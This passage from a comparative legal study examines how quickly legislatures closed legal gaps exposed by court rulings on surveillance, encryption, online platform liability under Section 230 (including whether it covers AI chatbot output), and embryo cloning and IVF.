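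The EU itself had not replaced the directive by July 2026, over twelve years after the ruling. González Vidal and Mildebrath write that national governments broadly favour common rules but disagree about their content. France has disputed the Court's approach, Estonia says the targeted retention that the judges suggested is impractical, and Germany has had no mandatory retention in force since 2010. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and it had hoped to do so by mid-2026, but at least one influential government had reservations.

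Many member states kept or wrote their own retention laws, which probably reduced the pressure on the EU to legislate. These laws are a patchy substitute. Eurojust and Europol, the EU's agencies for judicial and police cooperation, say that traffic data is routinely gone before investigators ask for it. British ministers rushed through DRIPA to prevent this, but another hurried law might also have been ruled unlawful, as DRIPA was.

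### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

In December 2013 US investigators got a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug case. Microsoft refused to hand them over because they were on a server in Ireland. It lost twice, and a judge held it in contempt, but on 14 July 2016 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not authorise warrants for emails held abroad. Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but urged Congress to revise the Act, which dated from before companies stored customers' messages around the world.

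The ruling bound federal courts in only three states, and judges elsewhere declined to follow it. Congress could have waited for the Supreme Court, by the reasoning of Lindquist and Yalof's study of appeals court rulings. But the Justice Department had lost access to evidence in every such investigation in the three states, and the usual alternative, a treaty request to a foreign government, was slow. Such a request might not work at all with Google, which moved data between countries automatically.

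The department asked Congress for legislation while it pursued its appeal. The Supreme Court heard the case on 27 February 2018, and the legal news site JD Supra reported that several justices asked why they shouldn't leave the issue to Congress. Members had introduced the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, three weeks earlier, and it became law on 23 March as part of a government spending bill. According to Amy Howe's *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot* (2018), the act requires email providers to disclose messages within their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep them.

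Microsoft, Apple, Google and Facebook supported the CLOUD Act. It let companies challenge some warrants that conflicted with foreign law, and it let friendly governments make agreements to request data directly from US firms. Britain had lobbied for such an agreement and got the first one. Microsoft and the Justice Department then asked the Supreme Court to dismiss their case (IELR Blog, *The CLOUD Act arguments for and against*, 2018), and the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) declared it moot on 17 April. By then the government had obtained a new warrant for the same emails, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CLOUD Act Guts Long-Awaited Microsoft Decision*.

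The bill appeared after 572 days and passed 45 days later. The magazine Reason complained in *Supreme Court Punts on Data Privacy Case* that Congress had buried the measure in the spending bill, where few people outside privacy circles noticed it. The Act is still in force, and Australia has since also made an agreement under it.

### Stored email and exported code

*United States v. Warshak* concerned the same 1986 Act. The Act required a warrant for emails stored for 180 days or less, but let investigators get older ones with a subpoena or a court order that was easier to obtain than a warrant. Investigators used these powers to collect about 27,000 of a businessman's emails in a fraud case. On 14 December 2010 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that emails have the same constitutional protection as letters and phone calls, and that the Act was invalid where it allowed investigators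 to get them without a warrant. The court still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith.

Technology companies and civil liberties groups wanted Congress to require warrants for all stored email. The House passed the Email Privacy Act by 419 votes to 0 on 27 April 2016, but the bill stalled in a Senate committee. Regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission objected that they could not obtain warrants, and some senators wanted to add new FBI powers. The House passed the bill again in 2017, but the Senate did not act. Meanwhile, large email providers had begun to insist on warrants everywhere, and the Justice Department had adopted the same practice. These changes gave the reformers most of what they wanted without a statute, so senators had little reason to act quickly.

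The *Bernstein* dispute ended with an agency formally changing its rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it. Export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, so he needed a government licence to post the code online. On 6 May 1999 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that this licensing system unconstitutionally restrained free speech.

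Congress already had a bill to loosen the export rules, with more than half the House as cosponsors, but it never reached a vote. On 16 September the White House announced that it would relax the rules itself. Two weeks later the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that it could rehear the case, and the ruling never took lasting effect. The new rules came out on 14 January 2000 and let people publish source code online if they notified the government.

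*Bernstein* is an open case by the definition used here, but hardly anyone is waiting for a statute. The agency fix satisfied the people who would have lobbied Congress, so a later statute is much less likely than the Kaplan–Meier estimate implies. The number of open cases in this field is therefore a better measure of how often legislatures act than of how many problems remain.

### Why Microsoft's case led to a statute and Apple's did not

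In February 2016 the Justice Department was trying to make Apple open two locked iPhones, one used by a gunman in the San Bernardino, California, attack that killed 14 people and the other by a drug dealer in Brooklyn. In both cases it relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their work. On 16 February a judge in California ordered Apple to help, but on 29 February Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused to order it. One of his reasons was that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required phone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps but exempted information services like Apple's. Congress had considered broader requirements but had not adopted them.

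Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein published a draft bill on 13 April 2016 that would have required companies to provide readable data when a court ordered it, but they never introduced the bill. Three senators introduced a similar bill in 2020, but it never left committee.

The government lost both the Microsoft and Brooklyn cases, and both courts pointed to Congress. The weight of the rulings explains part of the difference in Congress's response. An appeals court decided Microsoft's case, while Orenstein was a magistrate judge whose decision bound no other court, and the California order went the other way. But weight can't be the whole explanation, because *Warshak* was also an appeals court decision and did not lead to a statute.

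Investigators no longer needed Apple, which probably mattered more. The FBI paid an outside firm to open the San Bernardino phone and dropped that case on 28 March. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the firm had been close to a solution even as the FBI told the court that only Apple could help. In April someone gave investigators the passcode to the Brooklyn phone, and the government withdrew its appeal. Once investigators could open both phones, advocates of a statute lost their most persuasive examples. In the Microsoft case, by contrast, the government still couldn't get the emails.

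The companies' interests also differed between the two cases. A rule on where data is stored could give the Justice Department its evidence and the companies relief from conflicting laws, and with the Supreme Court about to rule, each side risked losing the case. Apple and most of the technology industry, by contrast, opposed the Burr–Feinstein draft. Cryptographers argued that no company could build a way in for the police without creating one for criminals. FBI director James Comey had also told senators in October 2015 that the administration would not seek legislation for the time being. Two cases are too few to show which difference was decisive, but the availability of a workaround also helps to explain the lack of a statute after *Warshak* and *Bernstein*. The comparison across all fields considers how well that explanation holds outside surveillance.

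### Laws on encryption without an exposing ruling

Britain and Australia passed laws to overcome objections like Apple's without first losing in court. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 November 2016, lets ministers issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a company to keep the ability to help investigators, including by removing encryption it has applied. Parliament had a deadline because the Act replaced DRIPA, which was due to expire, along with much older surveillance law, but no court had exposed a gap in access to encrypted data.

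Australia's government introduced its Assistance and Access Bill on 20 September 2018, saying police and spies needed the powers before Christmas because it feared terrorist attacks then. Parliament passed the bill on 6 December, the last sitting day of the year, after the opposition dropped its amendments. Officials can require companies to provide help or build new capabilities, but not to create a "systemic weakness". In both countries, ministers wrote the bill and could count on party discipline, so the technical case against access to encrypted data does not by itself explain why Congress failed to act.

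Canada is close to joining them. Its Commons passed Bill C-22, which covers police access to digital evidence, on 18 June 2026. The Senate passed it with amendments on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, and it now returns to the Commons. Senators rejected an amendment that would have stopped the government from forcing companies to weaken encryption. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, reports that Senator Tony Dean called the amendment unnecessary and harmful to the bill. The bill's decryption clause borrows from CALEA but, as Geist points out, extends to messaging services, which Congress had exempted. Judge Orenstein relied on the same exemption in 2016.

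The government says companies may refuse any demand that would create a "systemic vulnerability", but Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III*, call the result "backdoors by another name". Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has told both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than weaken its security. Police have sought such legislation for more than two decades. According to Geist's *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* (2026), they now say the encryption provisions would add little to what they can already obtain.

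The EU has moved the other way. In 2022 the Commission proposed rules against child sexual abuse material that would have allowed scanning of encrypted messages. Negotiators have provisionally excluded those messages, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). A temporary regulation adopted in July 2026 lets providers scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028, and talks on permanent rules resume on 8 December. The Commission is also backing research meant to give Europol better decryption tools from 2030, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access*. Those tools could give European police a workaround like the one the FBI found in 2016.

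A court ruling may soon expose a gap in British law too. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users Advanced Data Protection, an option that encrypts iCloud data so that Apple cannot read it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed on 19 November 2026 that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful, and is due to hear that question in the first half of 2027. If it decides that the 2016 Act does not authorise the notice, and any appeal fails, Parliament will face the choice Congress faced after the Brooklyn ruling, but British ministers are already committed to the power.

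## How fast did lawmakers respond to rulings on online platforms?

In 1995 a New York trial judge issued a ruling about an online service, and Congress overrode it in 260 days even though it bound no other court. Congress did not override Judge Orenstein's ruling on the Brooklyn iPhone, which also bound no other court. Two more American rulings on online platforms led to statutes, after 758 and 1,084 days. All three statutes came much faster than the 1,700-day median for overrides of Supreme Court decisions, though only one did much of what its sponsors wanted.

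### Prodigy and Section 230

Under American libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is usually liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because the company did not review what appeared on its forums.

Its rival Prodigy did intervene, using content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words and "board leaders" who could delete posts. In October 1994 an unknown user wrote on its "Money Talk" board that a share offering by Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, was a "major criminal fraud". The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. On 24 May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), held that Prodigy was a publisher. Its use of human monitors counted against it, as the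 Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explained in *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace* (1995).

A service now risked liability for the posts it left up only if it removed others. Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman who used both Prodigy and CompuServe, read about the case in the news and wrote a bill with Ron Wyden, a Democrat. They introduced it on 30 June, 37 days after the ruling. Cox (2020) recalls that no company or lobbyist contacted him about it, but his account deserves some caution because he was defending his own law against amendment when he wrote it.

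The bill could move quickly because Congress was already rewriting telecommunications law for the first time in more than 60 years, and Cox sat on the House committee in charge. The bill also offered an alternative to an amendment by Senator James Exon, which the Senate had voted 84 to 16 to add on 14 June. Exon's amendment made it a crime to show minors "indecent" material online. Cox and Wyden proposed instead to protect services that moderate and to keep federal regulators away from internet content. Speaker Newt Gingrich publicly attacked Exon's approach, and on 4 August the House added the Cox–Wyden amendment by 420 votes to 4.

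The two chambers then had to agree on one text. According to Cox, the Senate's negotiators would accept his amendment but would not drop Exon's, because 84 senators had publicly voted for it on a question about pornography. The negotiators kept both amendments, and staff put them under the same title. The conference report named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision that Section 230 would overrule, and President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on 8 February 1996.

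Cox calls that compromise logrolling but says it is a myth that the two amendments were a single bargain. In testimony to Congress, law professor Graw Leary (2024) connects Section 230 more closely to the wish to limit harmful material online. Either way, many of the 420 members who voted for it were probably opposing Exon's amendment as much as Justice Ain's ruling. Without Exon's amendment, Congress might have taken longer to respond to the ruling.

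The ruling was nearly overturned before Congress acted. In October 1995 Stratton Oakmont dropped its suit in return for an apology and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request that the court overturn the decision, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*. Ain refused that request on 11 December in a second order, *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. v. Prodigy Svcs. Co* (1995), reasoning that the law had not kept pace with the technology and needed a precedent. The ruling stood for another 59 days, until legislation overrode it.

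Federal courts blocked the indecency rules, Exon's half of the compromise, within months, and the Supreme Court struck them down on 26 June 1997 in *Reno v. ACLU*. The Court held that Congress, to keep some material from children, had suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to exchange. It quoted Senator Patrick Leahy's complaint that the Senate had acted "willy-nilly", without a hearing. Section 230 survived because it was a separate provision that nobody had challenged.

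Section 230 did far more than reverse one libel ruling. Its main clause forbids treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. In November 1997 a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that this protects a service even after a victim has told it about a defamatory post. The decision freed services even from the distributor's liability that Justice Ain's ruling had left with CompuServe, which moderated nothing. Section 230 does not protect a service that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, and most of the later litigation has been about when a service meets that test.

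### LaMacchia and the NET Act

Congress took four times as long to respond to a ruling issued five months earlier in the case of David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. LaMacchia ran a bulletin board on the university's network where people could upload and download commercial software. In April 1994 a grand jury indicted him over pirated programs that the U.S. Department of Justice (1994) estimated were worth a million dollars. He had charged nothing for them, and copyright infringement was a crime only if the infringer sought commercial advantage or private financial gain. Prosecutors therefore charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, much as British prosecutors had charged the Prestel hackers with forgery.

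On 28 December 1994 Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the charge. In his *Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (1994), he considered whether an existing law could be applied to a new kind of conduct. He relied on a 1985 case about bootleg Elvis Presley records, in which the Supreme Court had refused to apply a stolen-goods statute to copyright infringement. Stearns thought criminal penalties should probably apply to wilful copying on this scale even without a profit motive, but said that only Congress could create the crime.

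The government did not appeal *LaMacchia*, and the US attorney in Boston said he would ask the Justice Department about proposing legislation. Leahy introduced a bill in August 1995, but it did not pass. A much larger package to adapt copyright to the internet stalled in Congress in 1996. Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the successful bill, the No Electronic Theft Act, in July 1997, 940 days after the ruling. Congress passed it in November, and Clinton signed it on 16 December 1997, 144 days after its introduction. According to the House committee's report, the act was meant to reverse the "practical consequences" of *LaMacchia*.

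As with the Computer Misuse Act, most of the delay came before the bill that passed was introduced. Lawmakers were under little pressure to act quickly, since copyright owners could still sue and few households had connections fast enough to copy much software.

The NET Act made it a crime to copy or distribute works worth more than $1,000 in total within 180 days, whether or not the copier profits. It also widened "financial gain" to include receiving other copyrighted works in exchange. The first conviction came in August 1999, when Jeffrey Levy, a student at the University of Oregon, pleaded guilty to sharing software, music and films from a university account and got two years' probation. Prosecutors later used the Act against organised piracy groups. Millions of people began swapping music through Napster in 1999, and the record companies relied on civil suits to stop them, which they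 could have brought without the Act.

### Backpage and FOSTA

Section 230 produced the next gap. Backpage.com was a classified advertising site known for its sex adverts. Three young women sued it under a federal statute that lets trafficking victims claim damages, saying that traffickers had sold them through the site when they were minors. On 14 March 2016 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled against them in *Doe v. Backpage.com*. It held that Section 230 barred their claims because they treated Backpage as the publisher of other people's adverts. The judges added that if the harm outweighed the values behind Section 230, the remedy was legislation.

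Backpage edited its sex adverts and coached users to write "clean" ones, which Cox thinks made it a part-creator with no legal protection. He considers this the women's best argument, but they had expressly given it up, and the court could not raise it for them. In March 2018 a federal trial judge in Massachusetts allowed a new plaintiff to sue because she alleged that Backpage had rewritten her advert. That undercuts the claim that only a statute could help, although the same judge dismissed the claims of two other women who could not point to such editing.

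By then Congress had made up its mind, largely because of its own investigation. A Senate subcommittee had been examining Backpage since 2015. The company's chief executive defied its subpoena, and three days after the Boston ruling the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce it in court. The subcommittee's report drew on internal documents to describe how Backpage deleted words such as "lolita" and "amber alert" from adverts and then ran the edited adverts. The subcommittee published it on 9 January 2017, the day the Supreme Court declined to hear the women's appeal. Counting from that day would shorten the time to fix to 457 days, but a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on the legal question.

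The Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, at first opposed the bill that Senator Rob Portman introduced in August 2017. It reversed its position in early November, after the sponsors agreed to limit liability to those who knowingly assisted trafficking. That week Facebook, Google and Twitter had been answering questions in Congress about Russian interference in the 2016 election, which was an awkward time to oppose a bill about child trafficking. Companies such as Oracle, which hosted little content from the public, had already endorsed the bill.

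The House passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which by then included the core of Portman's bill, by 388 votes to 25 in February 2018. The Senate passed it 97 to 2 on 21 March, with Wyden, the co-author of Section 230, voting against. President Trump signed it on 11 April 2018, 758 days after the Boston ruling.

FOSTA ended Section 230's protection against certain state prosecutions and against victims' suits over conduct that violates the federal trafficking statute. It also made it a federal crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution.

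Prosecutors did not need the new offence for Backpage, because Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal law. The FBI seized the site on 6 April, five days before Trump signed the Act, and prosecutors relied on older laws against money laundering and promoting prostitution. In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Justice Department had used the new offence in only one case in almost three years. Nobody had won damages under it. Prosecutors told the auditors they had succeeded with other charges. The auditors also found that sites had moved abroad after the Backpage seizure and FOSTA, and that this had made evidence harder to get.

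Victims' suits have been more common, but in a 2022 case against Reddit, the appeals court in San Francisco ruled that a plaintiff must show that the platform's own conduct broke the trafficking statute, not just that it failed to keep traffickers' posts off the site.

Platforms reacted faster than prosecutors. Craigslist closed its personal adverts within two days of the Senate vote, saying it could not risk the rest of its service. Sex workers said they lost the sites they had used to screen clients and warn each other about dangerous ones. In a survey published in 2020 by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, 72 per cent of about a hundred online respondents reported more financial insecurity after FOSTA, and a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages are weak evidence of the scale of the harm. The survey also can't separate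 FOSTA's effect from that of Backpage's closure, which would have happened anyway. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld FOSTA but read the new offence narrowly, as covering roughly what aiding and abetting already covers.

### Rulings that Congress has not answered

Two other rulings on Section 230 have led to no statute. In *Herrick v. Grindr*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected a dating app after a man's former partner used fake profiles on it to send more than a thousand strangers to the man's home and workplace. In *Force v. Facebook*, the same court rejected claims that Facebook's recommendations had helped Hamas, and one of the judges urged Congress to reconsider a law written before such algorithms existed.

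| Exposing ruling | Date | Statute | Time to fix (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. LaMacchia* | 28 December 1994 | NET Act, 16 December 1997 | 1,084 |
| *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* | 24 May 1995 | Section 230, 8 February 1996 | 260 |
| *Doe v. Backpage.com* | 14 March 2016 | FOSTA, 11 April 2018 | 758 |
| *Herrick v. Grindr* | 27 March 2019 | None | Over 2,800 |
| *Force v. Facebook* | 31 July 2019 | None | Over 2,600 |

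The median response time for the five cases is 1,084 days. A search for every ruling that has extended Section 230 to an unforeseen use would find more cases in which Congress has not responded, and the median would rise or become impossible to calculate. *Zeran* would not be one of those cases. In 2002 a House committee reported that the courts had read Section 230 correctly and named that decision, so Congress can be taken to have accepted the result.

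### Attempts to amend Section 230 since 2018

Members of Congress have proposed dozens of changes to Section 230 since FOSTA, but none had become law by early December 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the EARN IT Act, which would have removed immunity over child sexual abuse material, in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2024 two senior members of a House committee proposed abolishing Section 230 at the end of 2025 to force Congress to write a replacement, but their bill did not pass either.

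Cox's account of the debate suggests why a majority is hard to build. Critics on the left think platforms remove too little, while critics on the right accuse them of censorship, so the two groups want to amend the same section in opposite directions.

In 2020 the first Trump administration also petitioned the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, to reinterpret Section 230 by regulation. Cox and Wyden (2020) told the commission that they had written the section as a rebuke to the idea that the commission should be responsible for internet content. The commission's chairman dropped the plan in January 2021. That same month Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, which he had issued partly because the bill did not repeal Section 230.

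Congress is now most likely to change the law through the defence bill. The STOP CSAM Act would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promote the abuse or host images of it. Victims could recover their losses or a fixed $300,000, and services could not use Section 230 as a defence, according to the anoni.net community's *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). Senators have put the Act in a package of changes to their version of the defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). The House version omits the right to sue, and the chambers had not published a joint text by 5 December. One of the Act's two sponsors, Senator Richard Durbin, retires in January.

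Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, objects to including the measure in a defence bill, which leaves little room for debate or amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group he works for, fears that courts could call an encrypted service reckless for hosting messages it cannot read. The text bars liability based on encryption alone, but a company would have to prove its technical defences at trial. More than 100 groups working against child exploitation have asked Congress to keep the measure in the bill. Even if the measure passes, it will not help adults such as the plaintiff in *Herrick*.

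A separate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would put duties on platforms without amending Section 230. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The House has passed its own version, and the chambers still have to reconcile the two.

While Congress has debated, judges have narrowed Section 230 immunity. On 10 April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state to sue Meta over Instagram features that the state says keep children hooked, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. In August the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect companies from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in their Techdirt posts on *section 230*, think this removes the law's main benefit, which was ending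 weak cases before they became expensive. If victims can increasingly sue under existing law, their advocates have less need for a new statute, and the platforms may be the ones who ask Congress for help.

### Does Section 230 cover what an AI writes?

Chatbot answers fit poorly into the 1996 law's categories, because the user supplies the prompt and the company supplies the model, but neither writes the reply in the ordinary sense. Most opinion favours leaving such answers unprotected, because the company is at least partly responsible for developing them. Reason reports that Cox takes this view, and GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument.

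AI companies have avoided testing whether Section 230 covers their models' output. Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* that they want to use both the First Amendment and Section 230 as defenses, and could lose both if a court ruled that a model's output is not speech at all. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company won on ordinary defamation grounds. As of Fortune's (2025) report, Character.AI had not relied on Section 230 either in suits over harm to teenagers. In July 2026, Google failed to get a suit over false accusations by its Bard chatbot dismissed. The court based its decision on established defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

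The nearest thing to a ruling came in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors said they had lost money to a share scam promoted on Facebook with adverts that Meta's AI tools had helped to write. On 24 March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because the language the tools added was "still the creation of Meta". In a companion case the same day, he held that Section 230 did protect Meta where the investors complained only that its algorithms had spread the adverts. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, interprets *Bouck* as suggesting that newly generated material falls outside the section. But the judge was only deciding whether the claim could proceed, and in June he dismissed the claim because federal securities law barred it.

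*Bouck* is too minor to count as a ruling that exposed a legal gap, so Congress's response time on AI output cannot be measured yet. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed explicitly excluding generative AI from Section 230, but Congress did not pass the bill. If a higher court also finds that Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's own words, victims will have what they wanted without a statute, and any pressure for a fix will come from developers. The White House is already sympathetic to developers. In March 2026 it recommended that Congress stop states from holding them liable when other people use their models unlawfully. If a court instead finds that Section 230 does cover a chatbot's own words, victims will ask Congress for another exception, as they did after *Backpage*.

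## How fast did lawmakers respond to rulings on genetic and reproductive technology?

Britain's Parliament and the Alabama legislature each took 19 days to respond to a ruling about human embryos, faster than any of the responses on surveillance or online platforms. The European Union took almost eight years to respond to a ruling on gene-edited plants. The US Congress has still not decided whether to reverse a 2013 ruling against patents on natural genes.

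| Exposing ruling | Date | Statute | Time to fix (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Court on cloned embryos | 15 November 2001 | Human Reproductive Cloning Act, 4 December 2001 | 19 |
| Alabama Supreme Court on frozen embryos | 16 February 2024 | IVF immunity law, 6 March 2024 | 19 |
| EU Court of Justice on gene editing, in England | 25 July 2018 | Precision Breeding Act, 23 March 2023 | 1,702 |
| EU Court of Justice on gene editing, in the EU | 25 July 2018 | Regulation on new genomic techniques, 17 June 2026 | 2,884 |
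| *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* | 13 June 2013 | None | Over 4,900 |

Lawmakers took a median of 1,702 days to close the five gaps, almost the same as the median for congressional overrides of Supreme Court decisions. They closed two in under three weeks, but the other three lasted more than four years. Two of those three came from a single ruling.

### Britain's ban on cloning people

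The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Six years later, scientists near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by removing the nucleus from an egg and fusing the egg with a cell from an adult sheep's udder.

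Ministers asked lawyers whether the Act would cover a human embryo made by cloning. The lawyers advised in 1997 that a court would look to the Act's purpose, which was to regulate embryos in general. The regulator therefore announced that cloning needed a licence and that it would never grant one for producing a child. The ProLife Alliance, which opposed cloning and destructive research on embryos, went to court to show that the Act did not apply. According to *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* (Pattinson and Kind, 2017), the group hoped that Parliament would then have to legislate and would ban cloning altogether.

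On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane ruled for the Alliance in the High Court. He thought the government had a powerful case, but he followed the Act's literal wording, which did not cover cloned embryos. Anyone could therefore create them without a licence, for research or for a pregnancy. Within hours the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori told the BBC that he planned to come to Britain for cloning research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain rushes to close legal loophole on human cloning*.

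The health secretary announced a bill the day after the ruling, and the government also appealed. According to the explanatory notes to the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (Department of Health, 2001), the Lords received the bill on 21 November and completed all the remaining stages on 26 November. The Commons passed it in one day, on 29 November. It received Royal Assent on 4 December and took effect immediately.

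Ministers had less to decide in those 19 days because they had announced in August 2000 that they would put the ban into statute, and Labour had repeated the promise in its 2001 manifesto. On 4 July 2001, the health minister Lord Hunt told peers that ministers would legislate "as soon as parliamentary time allows" (Hansard, 2001). The ruling made a bill they already wanted a priority. Hardly anyone opposed its aim, and one MP doubted that a single member present would speak in favour of human cloning.

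Hunt conceded in the Lords on 26 November (Hansard) that a government would usually wait for the end of the legal process. Ministers had done so while the Prestel prosecution was in the courts. Hunt said the circumstances this time were unusual because an American company had announced the day before that it had cloned human embryos. In the Commons three days later, his colleague Hazel Blears also pointed to people abroad who had said they would come to Britain to clone.

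### What the cloning Act left out

The Act created one offence, placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", punishable by up to ten years in prison. It did not restrict creating cloned embryos for research, exporting them, or placing them in an animal or an artificial womb. Blears accepted these omissions in Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*, calling the measure a way to "plug a legal loophole", and promised to return to them if the government lost its appeal.

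Several members objected to the haste. Baroness Knight told the Lords that "rushed legislation and good law are bad bedfellows" and complained that peers could not debate amendments that would have defined the bill's terms. Baroness Walmsley pointed out that a Lords committee on cloning research was about to report and that ministers had not consulted it. Parliament banned only the kind of cloning that nobody defended, so the Alliance and its supporters got much less than they had sued for.

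The government then won its appeal. On 18 January 2002 the Court of Appeal unanimously held that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002). The House of Lords agreed on 13 March 2003, in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). The Law Lords read the phrase about fertilisation as setting when the Act's protection of an embryo begins. Parliament was not trying to distinguish fertilised embryos from others in 1990, since no others existed then.

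The appeal would therefore have closed the gap 64 days after the High Court ruling, even without legislation. Antinori was unlikely to have produced a cloned pregnancy in Britain in that time, though ministers could not be sure of winning the appeal. The Act still had some value because it turned a regulator's policy into a criminal prohibition. If ministers had waited, the appeal would have established that the 1990 Act already covered cloned embryos, and there would have been no gap to count. This biases time to fix, because a ruling that a higher court soon reverses is counted only if the legislature acts before the appeal, so the recorded response is always fast.

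In the Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, the lawyer Emily Jackson, then a member of the regulator, predicted that the 1990 wording might eventually strain "beyond breaking point" and need a full revision. Parliament made that revision in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. The new definition covers embryos made by any method, but the Act allows only a "permitted embryo", made from an ordinary egg and sperm, to be placed in a woman. These rules replaced the 2001 Act when they took effect in October 2009.

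The 2008 Act also lets ministers use regulations to extend the definitions as science develops and to make exceptions to the rule on permitted embryos. In 2015 they used the second power to allow treatments that replace faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Parliament had to approve the regulations but did not need to pass another Act.

Even so, a new gap has opened because scientists can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells. According to *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, the usual assumption is that these are not embryos in law, so the ban on placing any embryo other than a permitted one in a woman does not apply to them. Doctors would breach their professional duties by placing one in a woman, and no court has yet had to rule on whether the ban applies.

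### Frozen embryos in Alabama

In December 2020 a hospital patient in Mobile, Alabama, walked through an unsecured door into a fertility clinic, took several frozen embryos out of storage and dropped them when the cold burned the patient's hand. Three couples who had stored the embryos after in vitro fertilisation (IVF) sued the clinic and the hospital. They relied on an 1872 statute that lets parents claim punitive damages for the wrongful death of a "minor child". A trial judge dismissed the claims, ruling that embryos in storage were not children.

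The Supreme Court of Alabama reversed that decision on 16 February 2024 in *LePage v. The Ctr. for Reprod. Med* (2024). Justice Jay Mitchell noted that the court had applied the statute to unborn children at any stage of development since 2011. The clinic wanted an exception for embryos outside the womb, but he found none in the text. He added that even if the word "child" were ambiguous, the state constitution's commitment to protecting "unborn life" would settle the matter. The state medical association had warned that liability would make IVF much more expensive, and Mitchell replied that such arguments should be made to the legislature. The ruling was the first in America to treat frozen embryos as children under a wrongful death statute, according to the Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024).

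According to ABC News' *Couple drops lawsuit that led to Alabama frozen embryo ruling*, three large IVF providers in the state stopped treatment, leaving patients part-way through a course. On 23 February Donald Trump, then campaigning for president, called on the legislature to find an immediate solution. Alabama's Republican legislators had generally supported legal protection for the unborn, but few of them wanted to be responsible for ending IVF. They were also already in session. The legislature normally meets for about three and a half months a year, and its 2024 session had opened ten days before the ruling. If the court had ruled in July, the governor would have had to call a special session or leave the clinics waiting until 2025.

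Legislators considered several ways to restore treatment. One Senate bill would have protected providers only if they followed commonly accepted standards of care (LegiScan, *AL SB160*, 2024), but it did not advance. A Democratic bill declaring that an embryo outside the womb is not a child also failed. The bill that passed originally included a clause repealing it on 1 April 2025, according to the Alabama Legislature's *SB159*, but legislators removed the clause before Governor Kay Ivey signed the bill on 6 March.

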